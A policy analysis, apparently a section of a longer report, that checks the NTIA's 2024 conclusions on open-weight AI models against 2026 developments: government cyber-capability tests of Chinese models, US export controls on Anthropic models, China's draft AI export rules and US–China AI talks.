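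CAISI also tested the model's safeguards. GLM-5.2 refused most requests that openly stated a malicious purpose, but it never refused when asked to build exploits in ten ExploitBench tasks. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the US models did. CAISI ran all these tests with the model's built-in refusals in place. Users can remove those refusals, so the results show the least help a malicious user could get, whereas OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss examined the worst case.

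Later that month CAISI and its British counterpart, UK AISI, published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study of a model from the company behind the open-weight Kimi K2 models. The study also includes the exploit-building benchmark. Shen (2026) reported in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, against an average of 76.2% for the top US models.

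CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.2 about three weeks after the model's release, too late for any restriction on that model to work. But the assessment also contains the leading indicator the NTIA asked for, because the closed models' higher scores suggest what open models may soon be able to do. By late October, Epoch AI had shown that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the fixes. It did so for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

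There is much less evidence that the government has carried out the rest of the procedure. CAISI's reports on DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 contain scores but tie none of them to a policy response. It is unclear whether any agency has set thresholds of the kind the NTIA proposed. The voluntary testing framework that the White House finalised in August 2026, under the June order on frontier models, could include them. The White House had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

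Reports conflict on whether the framework covers open weights. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported on 5 August that it would not. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) described the exemption as applying to US companies' models. On 13 August, *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (PYMNTS, 2026) carried a report that the White House was preparing to include powerful open-weight models in the testing. Outsiders could not check which account was right because the framework was unpublished.

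An exemption would go against the NTIA's advice, since testing before release matters most for a model that its developer cannot withdraw. A defender of the exemption could fairly reply that closed models provide the warning anyway as long as open models stay behind them, but a warning is useful only if somebody has the job of acting on it. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) recounts that the Commerce Department abruptly required an export licence for two closed Anthropic models in June 2026. American developers remain free to publish weights.

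The government also knows little about who uses open models, although the NTIA suggested tracking adoption as an indicator. In a November joint report on Chinese open-weight models, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and a partner committee found that American businesses already use these models widely and that much of this use is "hard to track".

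## Foreign actors, China and international coordination: what the report said and how it has held up

American businesses now run Chinese models, which is roughly the reverse of the NTIA's worry in 2024 that foreign governments would download American ones.

### Risks and benefits abroad

The agency referred to "countries of concern", but the main text of its geopolitical section doesn't name them, and China comes up only in the endnotes. One endnote cites a comment from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. CNAS wrote that leading Chinese developers had used the design and training process of Meta's Llama models to build models that performed similarly. Another endnote cites a newspaper article on China's dependence on American technology.

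The argument about risk starts from the claim that many American open models were more advanced than most closed models built in other countries. A country of concern could therefore take an American model for free and spend the savings on products, training specialists or other technologies. Its developers could study the model to improve their own designs, and its armed forces could adapt it to recognise targets, process signals or coordinate drones. Open models suit such work because they are cheap, they can run without a network connection, and the American developer cannot see how anyone uses them.

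The NTIA also thought open weights could undercut US controls on chip exports, which are meant to slow the training of advanced models in certain countries. A country that downloads finished weights doesn't need the chips to train a model of the same quality, but it still needs chips to run the model at scale. The agency conceded in an endnote that the number of chips saved depends on how heavily people use the model. Downloading a model also does not give a country the computing power to train a better one.

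The report offered little evidence of military risk. The NTIA wrote that some foreign actors were already experimenting with military uses, but gave no example. Its one concrete case of misuse by foreign states came from OpenAI, which had caught state-linked hackers using GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, both closed models. OpenAI argued that it could stop them only because it ran the models itself. The NTIA instead took the case to show that adversaries may use closed models even when open ones are available. It concluded that the marginal risk of open models to military and intelligence research was unknown.

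The same ease of copying also brings benefits. If foreign companies and governments can build on American models, they have less reason to develop their own, and the United States gains influence over how the world uses AI. The agency named South Korea, Taiwan, the Philippines, France and Poland as economies that support open models, and thought cooperating with them on these models would strengthen ties. It hoped that developing countries with access to American models would use fewer from countries of concern, and that products built on American models would reflect democratic values, though it admitted that this last outcome wasn't guaranteed. A developer can't publish weights for Poland and withhold them from China, so the United States has to accept the risks along with the benefits.

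The NTIA also worried about a "splinter-net", an internet divided by national rules on open models. If one country bans open weights and others don't, it has to block its citizens from foreign websites that host them. The NTIA thought that stricter countries might set the rules that others copy, even if strictness hurt their own innovation, and that the United States would then have less say over international standards.

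### The coordination argument

The NTIA argued that if other countries able to build such models allow their release, "the risks will persist regardless of U.S. policy". The effectiveness of a restriction would therefore depend largely on whether other governments adopt similar ones. RAND had similarly commented that anyone considering controls on an open model should ask which foreign actors could build an equally capable one.

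The effect of a US ban on open weights depends on how far American open models lead all others. A one-year lead means a ban delays everyone who relies on open weights by up to a year, while with no lead it achieves almost nothing. In 2024 the NTIA believed that American open models were ahead, so by its own account a ban would have had some effect. The argument that acting alone is futile rested mostly on a prediction that foreign models would catch up.

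The NTIA wanted the United States to develop compatible standards with "like-minded partners", work with allies so that open models support democracy, and engage with a wide range of international partners and forums. Those forums could include China, but the NTIA proposed no agreement with it. This is a large gap because, by the agency's own reasoning, the countries whose cooperation matters most are those best able to release powerful models themselves, most obviously China.

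### Chinese models take the lead

The prediction came true quickly. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), Chinese models have gained ground abroad since DeepSeek released R1 in early 2025, because their prices are low and they have become more capable. The best open-weight models are now Chinese. On 16 July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters. The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026) reports that within a day it had overtaken Anthropic's closed Fable 5 on a popular leaderboard for front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see), becoming the first Chinese model to lead that ranking.

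Chinese models have not caught up with closed American ones overall. Kimi K3 scored less than half as high as the top US models in the British and American governments' hacking tests. Cheung and Wang (2026) report in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* that leading Chinese AI founders put their country about two years behind because it has less computing power. However, the NTIA claimed that American *open* models outperformed most *closed* models from abroad, and that claim no longer describes the competition with China.

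Adoption has shifted as well. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre et al., 2025) found that Chinese developers had about 17% of Hugging Face downloads over the year to August 2025, and American companies about 16%. Downloads are a crude measure of adoption, since one user may download a model repeatedly while another serves millions of people from a single copy. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong et al., 2025) describes the global adoption of Chinese open models as widespread and urges governments to study how people deploy them before making policy.

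The United States lost this lead even though its developers were free to publish open models. The leading ones mostly chose to keep their best models closed. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) may also be right to warn that rules penalising open models would hand leadership in them to other countries. Some American developers have since responded to the competition. State of AI cites OpenAI's gpt-oss models of August 2025, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2, and Reflection AI, a start-up that raised $2 billion that October as an American answer to DeepSeek.

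The reversal weakens the NTIA's argument about risk. China has little need to save training costs by borrowing American weights when its own open models are better. Other countries of concern can still use American models, but they can use Chinese ones too, so restricting American releases would deny them little. American designs probably helped Chinese developers early on, as the CNAS comment suggests, but how much of that help came from the weights is unclear because Meta had also described its designs in published papers.

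The argument about benefits has grown stronger, but it now works in China's favour. An article in the online journal Lawfare compares China's open models with the cheap telecom equipment that Chinese companies supplied to Ethiopia. Ethiopia came to depend on the network, and needed years and a second Chinese supplier to regain some bargaining power. The comparison is imperfect because a downloaded model keeps working if its developer withdraws support, and the user can replace it with another. The article responds that weights are useless without the infrastructure around them, and that a country can come to depend on whoever supplies that infrastructure.

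Events in June 2026 accidentally tested the coordination argument. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person, even one living in the United States, access to its closed models Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Khawam recounts that Anthropic switched both models off worldwide because it could not check its users' nationality in real time. The next day Z.ai released GLM-5.2, which anyone can download and run. Another article in Lawfare presents the release as a deliberate response. Z.ai must have trained the model well before then, so only the timing and marketing could have been a response.

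Customers who lost access to the American models could switch to a Chinese one the next day, much as the NTIA had predicted. But the Chinese model, GLM-5.2, was weaker, scoring well below Anthropic's Mythos Preview in CAISI's test of exploiting browser flaws. The controls therefore kept some hacking ability from foreigners while they lasted. *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026), a policy brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, says that the US government imposed the controls because of the models' hacking ability and had removed them by early July. A similar restriction on American open models would withhold much less, because the Chinese alternatives are at least as good.

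### Military use of Llama

The NTIA lacked a military example, but one became public three months after its report. In November 2024, Reuters described a paper by six Chinese researchers, some of them from the Academy of Military Science, the main research body of the People's Liberation Army (PLA). They had fine-tuned an early 13-billion-parameter Llama model into ChatBIT, a tool for gathering intelligence and supporting operational decisions. The paper dated from June 2024, before the NTIA published its report. Meta said its terms prohibited any use by the PLA.

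The case confirms part of the NTIA's argument, because military researchers did adapt an American model and the licence did not stop them. But it does not show that the model gave China an important advantage, and the marginal risk looks small on the NTIA's test. The researchers reportedly used only about 100,000 military dialogue records and did not say whether anyone had put ChatBIT into service. According to the CNAS comment, Chinese developers already had their own models at about Llama's level, so the researchers could probably have started from one of those.

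Anthropic has since argued that the military danger from authoritarian governments' models doesn't depend on whether they publish the weights. In its view, the most dangerous model may be one that a developer trains in secret and gives only to the PLA. This is a good reason not to treat a ban on open weights as a defence against the Chinese military. It leaves open whether a ban would help against poorer states and non-state groups, which can't train such models and depend on what others release.

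### Export law and published weights

The US government first decided how export controls should treat open weights in January 2025, in the last days of Biden's presidency. The Commerce Department's AI diffusion rule extended controls from chips to the weights of the most advanced closed models. *The Open Weight Paradox*, a forum post, quotes the rule's exemption for any model whose developer has "published" the weights. The department reasoned that the benefits of letting developers publish without a licence "currently outweigh the risks posed by those models". This went further than the NTIA, which six months earlier had been unable to say whether the benefits or the risks were greater, though both agencies left room to change course.

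The rule did not control closed models weaker than the best open one, so a powerful open release could free some closed models from control. It also covered models trained abroad on US-controlled hardware, unless their developers made the weights public. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), pointed out that this gave countries facing limits on American chips a reason to release their models' weights. The rule could therefore have led to more open models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it.

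The exemption for published material is older than the diffusion rule and survived it. US export regulations generally do not cover technology that its owner has made public without restricting further distribution. A model under a permissive licence, such as GLM-5.2, fits that description well. Llama is less certain because Meta attaches conditions to redistribution. Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models, but only at the right chokepoints. Computing power may be one. On 15 November 2026 the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, BIS (2026), announced a rule to stop companies from getting around chip controls by renting advanced chips in third countries, but the announcement does not mention model weights.

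Export controls also don't affect Chinese models that Americans download. In January 2025 Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill to prohibit imports of AI technology developed in China. Meyers (2026), in *Where the Weight Lies*, asks whether the government could even implement a ban on open-weight models. The NTIA's splinter-net scenario suggests this would be hard, because the United States would be the restrictive country and would have to keep its citizens from downloading files available to the rest of the world. Such a ban might reduce American companies' dependence on Chinese suppliers, but it would not stop a foreign attacker from using the same models.

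### China's policy

China has officially encouraged open models while preparing to control some of them. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, President Xi Jinping urged his audience to seize a "rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source". Earlier that month, as CNAS (2026) notes, Reuters had reported that the Commerce Ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their most advanced models. The options included barring public release. Cheung and Wang expect a tiered system, with free release for basic models, security reviews for the most advanced, and domestic use only for the most sensitive. They think China supports openness because it is short of computing power, and that this support also gives Chinese chipmakers models to design for.

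The government published a draft on 16 October. MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), a joint announcement by the commerce and science ministries, proposes adding 23 AI technologies to China's list of prohibited and restricted exports. It excludes technology that has already entered the public domain through open-source release or academic papers. In an article for the state news agency Xinhua, Xie and Huang (2026), in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, report the ministry's explanation of how the draft would treat different cases:

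| Case | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Technology already open-sourced or published | Outside the controls |
| Open-sourcing an AI technology | Automatic licence or similar simplified procedure |
| Installing a restricted model on computers abroad | Controlled, with a simplified procedure for lower-risk cases such as a company's own overseas cloud |
| Access through a programming interface, website or app | Outside the controls on models |
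| AI-driven generation of malicious code | Export prohibited |

*China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), in the state-affiliated newspaper Global Times, also reports that the prohibited list covers core technologies of models trained on important sensitive national data. DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026) says the restrictions target top-ranked models, which might include successors to Kimi K3.

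*A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, a CNAS analysis published that October, called the draft a potential shift in Beijing's long-standing support for open models. The draft is milder than that title suggests, because the ministry says applicants for automatic licences can generally export as soon as they file. Still, requiring developers to file before publishing gives the government notice of a release, and officials could later make approval harder to get. The public could comment until 15 November. Until a final version takes effect, exporters of the listed technologies must register certain transfers in advance.

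The draft matters for the NTIA's coordination argument because China might limit some releases for its own reasons. The ministry said that hostile groups could use AI-generated malicious code against critical infrastructure, and that such tools could endanger humanity's common security as well as China's. The US government had cited hacking as the reason for its June controls on Anthropic. The two governments therefore share at least one concern, although China's prohibition covers a specific technology rather than open models with hacking ability in general.

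### The US–China talks

American and Chinese officials held formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and Biden and Xi discussed AI and nuclear weapons that November. According to AsiaOne, the two countries have agreed to keep humans in control of nuclear-weapons decisions. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reported on 24 September 2026 that the two governments had just held a new dialogue on AI. According to China's account of a summit in the United States that week, Xi told President Trump that the two sides could continue the dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse of AI (Stan, 2026, *‘Always under human control’*). *China and the US Say They've Agreed to Start Talks About AI* (Slashdot, 2026) quotes a Reuters report that the two countries agreed to discuss risks and benefits again in November and to set up a communication channel for AI-related incidents.

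None of these accounts lists open-weight models as a subject of the September talks or the round planned for November, and none shows that the two countries have discussed limits on releasing weights, let alone agreed on any. Officials may have raised open-weight models privately, and a dialogue about misuse could easily include them.
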